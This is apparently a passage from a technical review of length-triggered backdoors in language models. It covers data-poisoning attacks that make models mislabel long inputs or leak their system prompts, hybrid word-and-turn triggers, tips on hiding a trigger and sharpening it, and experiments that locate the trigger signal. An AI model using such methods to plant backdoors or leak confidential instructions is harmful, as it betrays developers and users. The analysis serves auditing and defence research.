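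Researchers disagree about how the positional signal arises. Haviv and colleagues conjecture that the model estimates how many tokens precede each one. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023) shows that a model need not learn to count, because a probe could read position even from a network with random weights and random input vectors, and did so better in deeper layers. *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024) summarises the statistical explanation. A late token averages over more predecessors than an early one, and an average of many random vectors varies less than an average of a few. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* proposes instead that the signal comes from nearby tokens having similar vectors. Several of these effects could operate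 in the same model.

Trained models without a positional encoding also seem to use relative distances. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained small models on ten tasks such as copying, sorting and addition. The attention patterns of the models without a positional encoding were closest to those of the models that used T5's distance table.

These models never had a positional encoding. The effect of removing RoPE from a model that already has it matters more to a defender. Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026) tried this on Llama 3.1 8B in *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*. They had found a single direction in the vectors of one attention head along which passages line up in the order of the text. They located it with a list of random nouns about 100,000 tokens long, and it also worked on a parliamentary transcript and on a novel with its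 sentences rearranged. With RoPE switched off, the order signal in that head became slightly stronger, and the direction stayed similar (cosine similarity of 0.69, where 1 means identical).

Pink and colleagues found little of this signal in a Llama model with random weights and conclude that training creates it. They looked for one dominant direction, while the 2023 result came from a probe, which can use any pattern in the hidden states. This difference may explain why the two results seem to contradict each other.

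Some developers remove the positional encoding so that a model can handle longer inputs, as *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) describes. Removing the encoding might also disable a length trigger, because the poisoned weights had adapted to rotated queries and keys. But the model would still have a position signal, so it would be a mistake to assume without testing that the removal had fixed the backdoor.

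### Reading length from a clean model

Wen and colleagues tested directly whether the hidden states of Gemma-3-4B encode input length. They trained a simple classifier on the last token's hidden state at every layer to separate inputs of at least 90 tokens from inputs of at most 65, with 100 examples of each. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random long input higher than a random short one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

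In a clean model fine-tuned to sort news stories, input length was easy to detect in the early layers. The signal weakened as the model classified the topic, but the AUC was still 0.90 at layer 34. In the backdoored model, the AUC was 1.0 at every layer. The poisoning preserved a representation of length that the clean model already forms and then partly discards before it answers.

The test does not show how small a difference in length the classifier could detect, because no input had between 66 and 89 tokens. The long and short inputs were also different stories, so the classifier may have relied partly on wording. A probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it.

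Pink and colleagues have better evidence that models use position information, although it concerns order rather than token count. They gave two Llama models an entire detective novel and asked which of two 50-word passages came first. The models were right at least 70% of the time when the passages were far apart and did little better than chance when they were close together. Removing the order direction from the attention head that carries it reduced accuracy by 10 to 15% in both models, to nearly chance level. Strengthening that direction in the smaller model improved accuracy by up to 9%. Clean models therefore use the position signal they contain when a task requires it.

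### Sliding windows, layers without encoding and rescaled rotation

Many recent models no longer apply RoPE in the same way in every layer. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, compare several of them:

| Model | Most layers | Remaining layers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | RoPE, window of 1,024 tokens | RoPE with slower rotation, no window | 5:1 |
| Gemma 4 | RoPE, window of 512 or 1,024 tokens | RoPE on some pairs only, no window | 4:1 or 5:1 |
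| Command R7B | RoPE, window of 4,096 tokens | No encoding, no window | 3:1 |
| SmolLM3 | RoPE, no window | No encoding, no window | 3:1 |

In some layers, a sliding window limits each token's attention to a fixed number of the most recent tokens. With a window of 1,024, the last token of a 3,000-token input cannot attend to the first, no distance exceeds 1,023, and the softmax sum has 1,024 terms once the window is full. In such a layer, a 3,000-token input looks much like a 2,000-token one. The remaining layers, usually called global, attend to the whole input, so the model can still distinguish the two.

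Length triggers work in both kinds of model. Wen and colleagues planted them in Qwen 3, which uses RoPE throughout, and in Gemma 3. But the Gemma backdoor they examined most closely had a threshold of 90 tokens, less than a tenth of the window, so the windowed layers behaved like ordinary ones in that experiment. A trigger set at 5,000 tokens would have to rely mainly on the global layers, and the 90-token result does not show how well it would work.

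Ruscio and colleagues report that in Mistral-7B, which they class as a sliding-window model, hidden states account for a growing share of the absolute-position signal in deeper layers. They attribute this to the window, but their inputs were only 256 tokens long, shorter than any window in the table. They also tested only one model of each design, so another difference between the models may be responsible.

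Enouen and Galhotra compared three models of 665 million parameters that differ only in how they handle position. The first uses RoPE in every layer. The second also limits half of its layers to a window of 128 tokens, and the third adds the same limit but removes RoPE from the other half, the global layers. Each model read a list of 20 objects and the boxes that held them, and a probe predicted an item's place in the list from the hidden state. The probe was right 94.8% of the time in the first model, 91.6% in the second and 82.7% in the third, compared with 5% for guessing. In all three models, a second probe identified the object in each box about 99% of the time, so the loss was specific to position.

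The same researchers tested whether each of 22 released models finds an item in a list by its place or by its content. They copied hidden states from one prompt into another and observed which answer the model gave. Place accounted for 65% of the classified answers in Qwen2.5-72B, which uses RoPE throughout, and for 22% in the smallest Gemma 4.

Models with unencoded global layers thus have a weaker position signal, at least for places in a list. Exact lengths may be harder for them to learn when the input is long, but a rough threshold should still be possible. The measurements do not show that these models are safer from length triggers, because an item's place in a list is not the same as the input's token count, and 82.7% is far above chance. Poisoned training would also reward the model for keeping whatever length signal it has, as it did in Gemma.

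Rescaling RoPE could change the input length at which a backdoor activates. Developers slow the rotation to make a model accept longer inputs than it was trained on. Some build the model with a slower rotation, replacing the 10,000 in the formula with 500,000 (Llama 3.1) or a million (Qwen 3). Others change the speeds of a finished model, with methods such as YaRN. The simplest version halves every speed. The pair from the worked example then turns by 0.05 radian per position, so the first and last tokens are 8.9 radians apart in an input of 179 tokens instead of 90. If a backdoor responds to these angles, its threshold would move to about 179 tokens, and an auditor who had tested the model before the change would have the wrong number. YaRN adjusts fast and slow pairs by different amounts, so the threshold might also become less sharp. These predictions follow from the formula. Neither Wen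 and colleagues nor the studies of positional encoding tested them on a backdoored model.

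## Length triggers: how they are learned and how precisely they fire

Even a clean model's hidden states carry information about the input's length, and poisoned fine-tuning has to make the answer depend on that information. Wen and colleagues measured how reliably this works, how few poisoned examples it takes and how closely the lengths that trigger the backdoor match the one the attacker chose.

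### Three conditions on the token count

Let *L(x)* be the number of tokens in the whole formatted input, including the chat template's tags but not padding. If the messages contain 80 tokens and the template adds 12, *L(x)* is 92, and it stays 92 if the software pads the input to 128 positions. The same text can have a different *L(x)* in another model, because tokenizers split text differently and templates add different tags.

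Wen and colleagues tested three conditions on this number:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{threshold:}\quad & L(x)\ge\tau\\
\text{band:}\quad & \tau_1\le L(x)\le\tau_2\\
\text{exact:}\quad & L(x)=\tau
\end{aligned}
$$

An exact-length trigger fires within a range one token wide, and a threshold trigger fires within a range that has no upper limit. A threshold suits an attacker who expects inputs to grow on their own, as conversations do, or an exact length if an accomplice can trim the message to that length.

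### Learning from examples that share only their length

In the news classifier example with a threshold of 90 tokens, the attacker adds training stories at least that long and labels them all World. They include a 104-token football report and a 131-token story about a bank merger. Training on the football report makes the model more likely to answer World for inputs that resemble it in subject, wording, length or any other respect. The clean examples undo most of this. They include many football stories labeled Sports, so the model doesn't learn to associate football with World. But if the clean stories are all short, none of them undoes the link between length and World.

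A simplified model makes the imbalance explicit. Suppose the score for World is *a(x)* + *w*ℓ(*x*), where *a(x)* depends on the content and ℓ(*x*) is 1 for long stories and 0 for short ones. Each round of training changes the weight *w* in proportion to

$$
\sum_x \big(y(x)-p(x)\big)\,\ell(x)
$$

Here *y(x)* is 1 if the story's label is World and 0 otherwise, and *p(x)* is the probability the model currently gives to World. Short stories drop out of the sum because ℓ is 0 for them. Every long story has the label World and adds a positive amount, so *w* grows until the model answers World to nearly all long stories, whatever they are about. A real network has no single weight for length, and its length signal varies by degree instead of being 0 or 1, but the poisoned examples push the network in the same direction.

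### Results on four models and three tasks

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on AG News: Gemma-3-4B, Qwen3-4B, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo-3-7B. The success rate was at least 96% for every model in all three conditions. Qwen and Phi reached 100% in all three, while Gemma reached 96.88% with an exact length and 99.49% with a threshold. Gemma's accuracy on clean inputs was 91.01% with the exact-length trigger and 91.68% without a backdoor.

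The test sets were probably small. The exact-length rate of 96.88% is 31 out of 32, and the clean model's base rate of 25.00% is 8 out of 32. Gemma's results for the other two conditions fit test sets of 158 inputs for the band and 196 for the threshold. If the exact-length test had 32 inputs, one more failure would lower its rate by three points, so small differences between models or conditions mean little. The gap between 25% and 96.88%, however, is much too large to be chance.

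The attack also had a success rate of 99.56% on MNLI, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, the rate was 99.92%. The base rates should be about a third for MNLI and a quarter for MMLU, if the correct answers are evenly spread over the options. Clean accuracy hardly changed on MNLI but fell by about 5.6 points on MMLU. Wen and colleagues suggest that tasks requiring a lot of knowledge are more sensitive to poisoning. A loss of that size could reveal the attack, but only to an owner who has a clean model for comparison.

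Model size made little difference. The attack's success rate stayed close to 100% in Gemma models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters, and the largest model lost 0.5 points of clean accuracy. The attack also worked when Wen and colleagues trained only a small set of extra weights and kept Gemma-3-4B's original weights fixed. Two methods of this kind, LoRA and DoRA, gave success rates of 100% and 96.88%, and clean accuracy fell by at most 1.9 points.

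These results are good for the attacker, but they cover a narrow range of input lengths and models. The 90-token threshold in the closely studied Gemma model is about the length of a paragraph, whereas people routinely give chatbots documents of many thousands of tokens. The trigger was less reliable in Wen and colleagues' one test on longer inputs, which used tool calls in conversations of several hundred tokens. None of the models had more than 12 billion parameters or was a deployed commercial system. All the results come from one research group, and no other group appears to have repeated them.

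### Ninety poisoned stories and 250 poisoned documents

The length backdoor had an average success rate of 91.43% (± 8.49%) with 90 poisoned examples, about 3% of the usual fine-tuning set, which had 3,000 clean examples. The rate came close to 100% when the poisoned share reached about 5%.

It is tempting to set this beside the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed to plant a word trigger during pre-training, where 100 documents were not enough. But the two experiments differ in almost everything that could affect the count:

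| | Length trigger (Wen and colleagues) | Word trigger (Souly and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Stage of training | Fine-tuning | Pre-training from scratch |
| Poisoned examples | 90 | 250 |
| Share of the training data | About 3% of examples | 0.00016% of tokens in the largest model |
| Payload | One of four topic labels | Gibberish |
| Measure of success | Share of answers with the attacker's label | Rise in the perplexity of the output |

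The examples also differ in size. Poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain about 420,000 tokens, while ninety news stories of around 100 tokens would contain about 9,000. The gibberish payload is also harder to teach, because a language model has to learn to write gibberish from scratch, while the classifier already answers World about a quarter of the time.

A closer comparison is a 2023 experiment that Souly and colleagues cite, in which 100 poisoned fine-tuning examples were enough to make Google's T5 treat chosen words and phrases as negative. That is close to 90, but the model, task and payload again differ. Testing whether a length is harder to learn than a word would require planting both triggers in the same model, with the same data and payload, and varying the number of poisoned examples.

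### Leaking instructions the model had never seen

When the payload is a fixed label, the model can memorise it. To test a payload that changes with the input, Wen and colleagues trained a model to reveal its system prompt, the developer's confidential instructions, when the input was long enough. The poisoned examples randomly combined ten common system prompts with ordinary user questions. They then tested the model on system prompts it had not seen in training, and counted an answer as a leak only if it contained the prompt's exact text.

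With a threshold of 64 tokens, the model leaked the prompt in 15% of trials at 60 tokens and in 100% at 67. Whenever it began its answer in the learned format, the prompt that followed was correct.

Wen and colleagues repeated the test with random strings of letters and digits, because the model could have guessed ordinary system prompts, many of which resemble each other. They checked by web search that the strings had not been published, so the model could not have memorised them. It copied the strings less reliably than normal sentences but still leaked them at a high rate once the input was long enough.

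The random combinations in training explain why the model learned to copy. Always reciting one memorised prompt out of the ten would have been right on about a tenth of the poisoned examples, while copying whatever is at the start of the input is right on all of them. Language models can already copy text, so the poisoned examples only had to connect that ability to length. The payload *r(x)* is a rule that returns part of the input *x*, so the attacker doesn't need to know the secret, which the developer may not even have written at the time of poisoning.

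*L(x)* counts the system prompt as well as the user's message. If a commercial chatbot had 500 tokens of instructions, its input would pass a threshold of 64 before the user typed anything, so the backdoor would leak the instructions in reply to the first greeting and the owner would notice at once. To keep the backdoor hidden, the attacker would have to guess the length of the system prompt and set the threshold well above it.

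### A gradual boundary

In the same experiment, the length trigger was imprecise around its 64-token threshold. The model leaked the prompt in 55% of trials at 63 tokens, where an ideal trigger would never fire, and failed to leak it in 25% of trials at 65 tokens, where an ideal trigger would always fire. All the rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests 20 trials at each length, so any one rate could easily be off by ten points or more. The classifiers also fired some of the time on inputs one token away from the chosen length.

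An S-shaped curve describes this better than a step. Suppose the probability of the payload at length *L* is

$$
P(L)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(L-\mu)/d}}
$$

where μ is the length at which the backdoor fires half the time and *d* sets the width of the transition. With μ = 62.5 and *d* = 1.5, values chosen here to fit the measurements, the curve comes close to the observed rates:

| Length in tokens | 60 | 61 | 63 | 65 | 66 | 67 | 68 |
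|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured leak rate | 15% | 35% | 55% | 75% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Curve | 16% | 27% | 58% | 84% | 91% | 95% | 98% |
| Ideal trigger | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Wen and colleagues attribute the gradual transition to RoPE. If the model's internal signal is nearly the same for 63 tokens as for 64, its answers will be too. But RoPE's fastest-rotating pairs of dimensions clearly separate neighbouring positions, so the encoding itself may not be the cause.

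The blur might instead come from the way a network stores a count. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text, which requires it to track the number of characters since the last line break. They found ten internal features that each respond to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider as the count rises. Together, the features trace a curve through a six-dimensional space, with neighbouring counts close together. Probes trained to read the count, from 1 to 150, were typically off by about 5 characters.

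They explain the curve as a compromise. A separate direction for each count would take 150 dimensions. Placing all the counts along one direction would require very long vectors, or neighbouring counts would be too close to tell apart. A curve uses only a few dimensions and keeps distant counts well separated, though neighbouring counts remain similar.

Even so, Haiku breaks lines in the right place with high probability by the third line of a text. Several attention heads compare the current character count with the line width, each at a different offset. One of these heads produces nearly the same output for 5 remaining characters as for 17, but the sum of the heads' outputs distinguishes the two cases. A model can therefore make a precise decision from an imprecise count if it has had enough training. Text with fixed line widths is common in pre-training data, but a model may see only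 a few hundred poisoned examples of a length backdoor.

This supports the general idea that models store counts as smooth quantities, but Haiku was counting characters in a line and worked out the total from the lengths of the tokens. A model could get a token count directly from position. If models store token counts the same way, the widening ranges suggest that a trigger set at several thousand tokens would have a much broader transition than one set at 64. Wen and colleagues did not test this directly.

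The choice of training examples also affects the width. Suppose the clean examples all have fewer than 50 tokens and the poisoned ones have at least 90. A gradual rise in firing between 50 and 90 tokens then fits the data as well as a sudden jump anywhere within that range. Wen and colleagues therefore added more examples with lengths near the boundary, using normal answers for those that did not meet the trigger condition. This reduced firing just outside the trigger range, but it also lowered the success rate at some lengths that had previously triggered the backdoor reliably.

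If the extra examples move the curve's midpoint from 62.5 to 66 tokens without making it steeper, the rate at 63 tokens falls from 58% to 12%, but the rate at 67 also falls, from 95% to 66%. Avoiding this trade-off would require a steeper curve.

Word triggers can be imprecise too. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that parts of a trigger phrase or corrupted versions of it often work, and that in some models a single token from the phrase is enough. Li and colleagues replaced the trigger words in their backdoored models with alternatives and still obtained harmful answers. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, however, models seldom responded to phrases that only looked like the trigger. The precision of a word trigger therefore seems to depend on the attack and on which variants the researchers test.

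Near misses are a bigger problem for the attacker when the trigger is a length rather than a secret phrase. Ordinary users almost never type half of a secret phrase, but an input one token shorter than the target length is about as common as one that matches it. If an exact-length backdoor always fires at its target and fires half the time on inputs one token shorter or longer, ordinary use will set it off about twice as often as the attacker planned. A threshold trigger with the same imprecision adds few unplanned activations, because it is meant to fire on all longer inputs anyway.

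### Benign examples that meet the condition

So far, the poisoned examples have had the trigger lengths almost to themselves. Real training data may include normal stories of the same lengths with correct labels, and these contradict the backdoor. Wen and colleagues added such examples on purpose and measured Gemma's success rate again:

| Benign examples added | Exact length | Band | Threshold |
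|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 96.88% | 98.10% | 97.96% |
| 50 | 96.68% | 96.20% | 96.43% |
| 100 | 78.12% | 86.71% | 94.90% |

Clean accuracy, rounded to the nearest point, was 91% or 92% in all nine cases. Twenty or fifty benign examples had little effect, but a hundred weakened the exact-length trigger most and the threshold trigger least. If the exact-length test had 32 inputs, the fall from 96.88% to 78.12% is a difference of six inputs, which would occur by chance about one time in twenty. The evidence for the band trigger's decline is stronger, because the difference is 18 inputs out of 158.

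In the simplified model, a long story with a correct label other than World subtracts *p(x)* from the sum, so the weight on length stops growing sooner. A story that is clearly about sport can then outweigh it. Wen and colleagues attribute the threshold trigger's resilience to its breadth, which lets the model learn from poisoned examples of many lengths and treat the benign ones as outliers. The blur may also contribute, because an exact trigger has clean examples just below and just above its target. The model represents those lengths similarly, so these examples weaken the backdoor at the target as well.

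The comparison gives each trigger the same number of benign examples, but ordinary data would not. If lengths were spread evenly from 1 to 1,000 tokens, a collection would need about 100,000 examples to include 100 of exactly 950 tokens, but only 1,000 examples to include 100 of more than 900. The same number of contradicting examples weakens an exact-length trigger more than a threshold trigger, but ordinary data will usually contain many more examples that contradict the threshold trigger.

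The number of poisoned examples needed for a length trigger may not stay constant as datasets grow. For a word trigger, the number hardly changed when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 100,000 clean examples instead of 1,000. The added examples did not contain the trigger, so they did not contradict the backdoor. If the trigger were a length threshold, clean data with a natural range of lengths would include examples above the threshold with normal responses, and the number of these would grow with the dataset. The attacker would have to add more poisoned examples or choose a threshold above nearly all the lengths in the clean data. Wen and colleagues did not test whether either approach works or what its drawbacks are.

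### Combining a word with a length or a turn

An attacker can make accidental activation rarer by requiring two conditions at once. *Lethe* (2025), a paper on removing backdoors, makes this point about multi-word triggers. A trigger can also combine a length with a word. If one input in ten is long enough and one in 5,000 contains the word, about one in 50,000 meets both conditions, assuming they are independent.

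Wen and colleagues built a hybrid trigger that requires the input to start with "cf" and reach a minimum length. Like Huang and colleagues, they trained on counterexamples. Their first attempt used equal numbers of inputs with only the word, only the required length, and both, plus a larger set with neither. The model still responded to "cf" in inputs that were too short.

The two signals differ in how easy they are to use. The token "cf" has its own vector and is either present or absent, whereas length is a graded quantity that the model has to estimate. The model learns the clear signal quickly and the weak one only partly, which Wen and colleagues call feature dominance. The numbers of examples cannot explain this, because the data had as many inputs with just the word as with just the length, so relying on either signal alone would have produced equally many errors.

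They corrected it the same way they had sharpened the boundary, by adding more training examples near the threshold that met only one condition. The model then produced the payload at about the base rate on inputs that contained "cf" but were too short, and the success rate rose steeply at the threshold, making this the sharpest length boundary in their experiments. This suggests that the model has fairly precise information about length, and that the blur in the simpler triggers comes at least partly from the training examples.

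Lu and colleagues combined "cf" with a turn trigger that applies from the ninth turn onward. Across four open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, the success rate ranged from 95.64% to 98.71% and averaged 97.2%, about one percentage point lower than with the turn trigger alone. They tested all four combinations of the two conditions and concluded that neither is sufficient by itself. The second set of figures for this test appears to be the Clean Rate. If so, the models behaved normally at least 99.98% of the time on inputs that should not trigger the backdoor.

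Lu and colleagues do not report that the word dominated. One likely reason is that turns are easier to tell apart than lengths, since each new turn adds its own role tags and usually many tokens. Another is that their altered training code penalizes the model for giving the payload a high probability on an input that does not meet the full condition. When they removed this penalty from the turn-only attack on Qwen, the Clean Rate fell from 99.99% to 97.44%. An attacker who can only contribute data cannot add this penalty and must rely on counterexamples, as Wen and colleagues did.

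An overall Clean Rate could still miss a weakness, because most inputs that fail the combined condition are easy cases, such as a second turn without "cf". The hardest case is an eighth turn that contains "cf", where the backdoor would fire too early if the word outweighed the turn number at all.

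## Which positional signal sets off the backdoor

Long inputs differ from short ones in several ways, and in ordinary text these differences increase together, so Wen and colleagues' success rates cannot show which one triggers the backdoor. To find out, they took a Gemma-3-4B model backdoored to answer "World" to news stories of 90 tokens or more, and changed one property of its input at a time.

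### Five explanations and what they predict

The backdoor might respond to the absolute position index of the last token or to the relative distance between the last token and the first. In a 90-token input indexed from 0, both are normally 89, but adding 40 to every index raises the last token's index to 129 and leaves the distance at 89.

The causal mask provides another candidate signal, the number of tokens that the last token can attend to. Ruscio and colleagues found that the absolute-position signal in Llama's attention scores was about as strong on random tokens as on natural text, so it doesn't depend on what the text is about.

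The remaining explanations involve no position signal inside the model. The backdoor might respond to the length of the stored sequence, including padding. Or the model might have learned some feature of wording or format that the long training stories shared, rather than their length.

Wen and colleagues tested stories well below the threshold. The table shows what each explanation predicts for these stories, and the last row gives the share of World answers (the base rate is about a quarter).

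| If the backdoor responds to | Add 80 to every index | Triple every index | Add 50 masked padding tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute index | Fires | Fires | Fires with padding on the left, if the software numbers the padding |
| Relative distance | Does not fire | Fires | Does not fire |
| Number of visible tokens | Does not fire | Does not fire | Does not fire |
| Physical length | Does not fire | Does not fire | Fires |
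| Wording or format | Does not fire | Does not fire | Does not fire |
| Measured rate of World answers | 24.2% | 100% | 26.7% |

Only relative distance fits all three results. But in Gemma, two of the three columns would look the same whatever rule the model had learned, so nearly all the evidence comes from tripling and doubling the indices.

### Token attribution

Before these tests, Wen and colleagues looked for the trigger with Integrated Gradients, a method that estimates how much each input token contributed to the output. The method gradually changes a neutral input into the real one and adds up how strongly the output responds to each token's vector along the way.

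In a model backdoored with the trigger word "cf", attribution was concentrated on "cf". The length-backdoored model was given a story that crossed the length threshold just after the word "proportions". Attribution was higher around and after that point, and no single word dominated.

This is some evidence against a hidden trigger word, but it can't distinguish between the other explanations. Late tokens may get high attribution even in a clean model, because the model computes its answer at the last position and the causal mask tends to favour attention between nearby tokens (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Behind RoPE*). A clean model's attributions for the same story would show how much of the pattern is normal.

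The method is also, by design, poorly suited to detecting a length trigger. It changes the tokens' vectors but not their number, so the neutral version is as long as the real story and already meets the trigger condition. The attributions divide up the difference in output between the two versions, to which a pure length rule would contribute nothing. Wen and colleagues treat the analysis as correlational and use it only to motivate the interventions.

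### Shifted indices and masked padding

In the shift test, Wen and colleagues gave the model stories of 30 to 60 tokens and added 0, 40 or 80 to every position index. The model answered World 24.2% of the time with each shift. Adding 80 gives every story a last index of at least 109, so a backdoor that responded to absolute index should have fired on all of them. Adding 40 should have been enough to trigger it on stories of 50 tokens or more, because their last index would pass the threshold.

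A uniform shift in position does not change RoPE's attention scores, so the absolute-index explanation was already very unlikely, and the result adds little evidence against it. The model would have given the same answers if its backdoor responded to visible tokens or to a particular word, such as "football".

In *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) shifted the position indices of ordinary models by up to 1,024 positions, in four ways that occur when software serves a model. The 21 models with RoPE or ALiBi changed 40 of their 948,000 answers. Twelve models that add a learned vector for each position, such as GPT-2, lost between 13 and 52 percentage points of accuracy when all indices moved by 256. A shift test could therefore reveal something about a backdoor in GPT-2, but the tester would have to separate the backdoor's effect from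 the general loss of accuracy.

Rounding makes RoPE slightly sensitive to shifts in position, although they cancel out in its formula. In *When Precision Meets Position*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that shifting the indices of Llama-2-7B changed its attention in BFloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, but not with 32-bit numbers. Most of the change came from the first token, which a length trigger might use as its reference point, and the change grew with the length of the input. But their main measurements used texts of 4,096 tokens, and on Gemma's short stories the firing rates were identical to one decimal place.

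Wen and colleagues padded 50-token stories with 50 masked dummy tokens, placed either before or after the story. The model answered World 26.7% of the time in both cases, the same rate as without padding. On real 100-token stories, it answered World every time.

The mask gives dummy tokens an attention weight of zero, so they can't affect the answer under any of the rules the model might have learned. Padding on the left could at most shift the real tokens' indices by 50, which does not change RoPE attention. The test is still a useful check on the software. The result also means that a company can pad short inputs to batch them with longer ones without setting off the backdoor.

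### Stretched indices

The stretching test multiplies every position index by 2 or 3. The model reads the same 30 to 60 tokens, with the same causal mask, but every distance between tokens doubles or triples. The share of World answers rose from 24.2% to 81.7% with doubling and to 100% with tripling.

The backdoor apparently fired on stories far below its threshold when relative distance changed. The text stayed the same, so wording cannot explain this. The number of visible tokens and the physical length also stayed the same, so neither can be the only thing the backdoor responds to.

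If distance is the signal, one can estimate how often it should fire. The following calculation is not from Wen and colleagues. It assumes that the stories' lengths were spread evenly from 30 to 60 tokens and that the boundary is perfectly sharp. With a multiplier *k*, a story of *n* tokens has the first-to-last distance of a 90-token input if

$$
k\,(n-1)\ \ge\ 89
$$

For *k* = 2, this holds from 46 tokens upward, which is 15 of the 31 possible lengths. Those stories should all get the answer World, and the others should get it at the base rate of 24.2%:

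$$
\tfrac{15}{31}+\tfrac{16}{31}\times 0.242\ \approx\ 0.61
$$

| Multiplier | Lengths that reach a distance of 89 | Predicted rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 31 | 24% | 24.2% |
| 2 | 15 of 31 | 61% | 81.7% |
| 3 | 30 of 31 | 98% | 100% |

The prediction is accurate for tripling but about 21 points too low for doubling. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because the measured rates are consistent with a test set of 120 stories, and a gap that large would then be more than four standard errors.

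A blurred boundary would raise the rate, because some doubled stories shorter than 89 tokens would also set off the backdoor. A sharp boundary would have to lie at about 74 tokens instead of 90 to produce a rate of 81.7%, so the blur would have to extend well below the threshold. The transition in the prompt-leak experiment was only a few tokens wide, but it could be wider here if the model saw few training stories between 65 and 90 tokens long.

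The assumption about lengths could also be wrong. If three quarters of the test stories had at least 46 tokens, the same calculation gives about 81% with no blur. Firing rates for each story length would distinguish between these possibilities, but Wen and colleagues report only the average.

A more serious concern is that stretching also disturbs models that have no backdoor. As a control, Zhang and colleagues kept the position indices of the first part of a prompt and shifted the rest later, which lengthened every distance between the two parts. With a gap of 64 positions, accuracy changed by up to 44 points. The change was statistically significant in 63 of 64 combinations of RoPE model and gap size. Some of Gemma's World answers might therefore be classification errors caused by stretching rather than effects of the trigger.

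Confusion alone probably does not explain the result. The classifier has four labels, and a confused model would have to choose World every time to reach 100%. That could happen if Gemma defaults to World whenever its input looks strange. Stretching the same stories in a clean Gemma classifier and counting the World answers would test this, but Wen and colleagues give stretched rates only for the backdoored model.

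### Enough, but perhaps not necessary

Even if the stretched stories did set off the backdoor, the experiment shows only that greater relative distance is sufficient, not that it is necessary. The model may also have learned to respond to visible tokens.

The simplified model of poisoned training shows why. Give it two length signals instead of one, so that the score for World is

$$
a(x)+w_d\,d(x)+w_v\,v(x)
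$$

where *d(x)* is 1 if the first and last tokens are far apart, and *v(x)* is 1 if the last token can attend to many others. In every training story the two signals are equal, so the data determine only the sum of the weights. Training increases both. In a stretched short story *d* is 1 and *v* is 0, and the backdoor fires, so *w<sub>d</sub>* must be large enough by itself. The weight *w<sub>v</sub>* could be close to zero, or it could also be large enough by itself.

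(Tripling also overshoots. A 60-token story ends up with a first-to-last distance of 177, and the surplus could make up for a missing signal from visible tokens.)

The reverse test, which uses a long story with compressed position indices, would measure *w<sub>v</sub>*. Halving every index in a 120-token story reduces the distance between the first and last tokens from 119 to 59.5, but the last token can still attend to all the others. World answers should then fall to the base rate if the backdoor needs distance, but continue if visible tokens are enough. Wen and colleagues do not report such a test.

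*How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) shows that compressing the indices is equivalent to slowing RoPE's rotation, which developers already do to make models accept longer inputs. According to *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026), this makes neighbouring tokens harder to tell apart and somewhat worsens performance at the lengths the model originally handled. A fall in World answers might be partly due to this general impairment, so the test also needs a clean model for comparison.

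The stretching test can't show which distances matter, because it lengthens both the distance between neighbouring words and the distance to the first token. A single gap, like the one in Zhang and colleagues' control, would help to separate them. If a 50-token story has 40 skipped positions right after the first token, its last token is 89 positions from the first, while the words of the story keep their normal spacing. If the backdoored model answered World on such stories more often than a clean model did, that would support the idea that some attention head measures length by the distance to the first token.

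### What the layer probe adds

Wen and colleagues probed each layer to test how far length information persists through the network. In the last layer, the probe scored a long story higher than a short one in about nine pairs out of ten in the clean model (AUC 0.90) and in every pair in the backdoored model (AUC 1.0).

Wen and colleagues conclude that poisoning makes the model carry the length signal through to its output. That is plausible, but the last layer also contains the answer the model is about to give. The backdoored model answers World to almost all long stories and about a quarter of short ones. If a probe detected only whether the answer will be World, it would correctly rank about three quarters of the pairs of one long and one short story and tie on the rest, for an AUC of about 0.875 with ties counted as half. The measured AUC is higher, but differences in how strongly the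 model favours World could explain some of the gap. The last-layer result may therefore reflect the payload as much as the trigger.

*Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports that, during training, Pythia-6.9B's hidden states encoded whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, and a probe could detect this before the model's output reflected it. The probe and the model's output layer can read the same hidden state along different directions.

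The probe also cannot distinguish between the five explanations, because long stories differ from short ones in all five respects. Training the probe on ordinary stories and then applying it to stretched ones would be more informative. If it classified a tripled 50-token story as long, the representation it reads would depend on distance.

### One model and one condition

Wen and colleagues ran all these interventions on one model, Gemma-3-4B, with one trigger condition, a threshold of 90 tokens. They did not repeat the interventions on the other three models they had poisoned or on the model that leaked its system prompt.

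The answer could differ in other models. If a model's global layers have no positional encoding, stretching the indices does not directly affect those layers. A trigger set at several thousand tokens might have to rely on them, and therefore on visible tokens. In a model with learned position vectors, the backdoor could plausibly depend on absolute index.

A backdoor in Gemma that fires only within a band of lengths, such as 90 to 110 tokens, would allow a stricter test of the distance explanation. Doubling the position indices of a 50-token story gives it the same first-to-last distance as a 99-token input, which is inside the band. Tripling them gives it the distance of a 148-token input, which is outside. If distance is the signal, the backdoor should fire when the indices are doubled but not when they are tripled. If the model answered World only because stretching confused it, more stretching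 would be unlikely to restore the correct answer.

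## Activation by ordinary conversation: growing context and turn number

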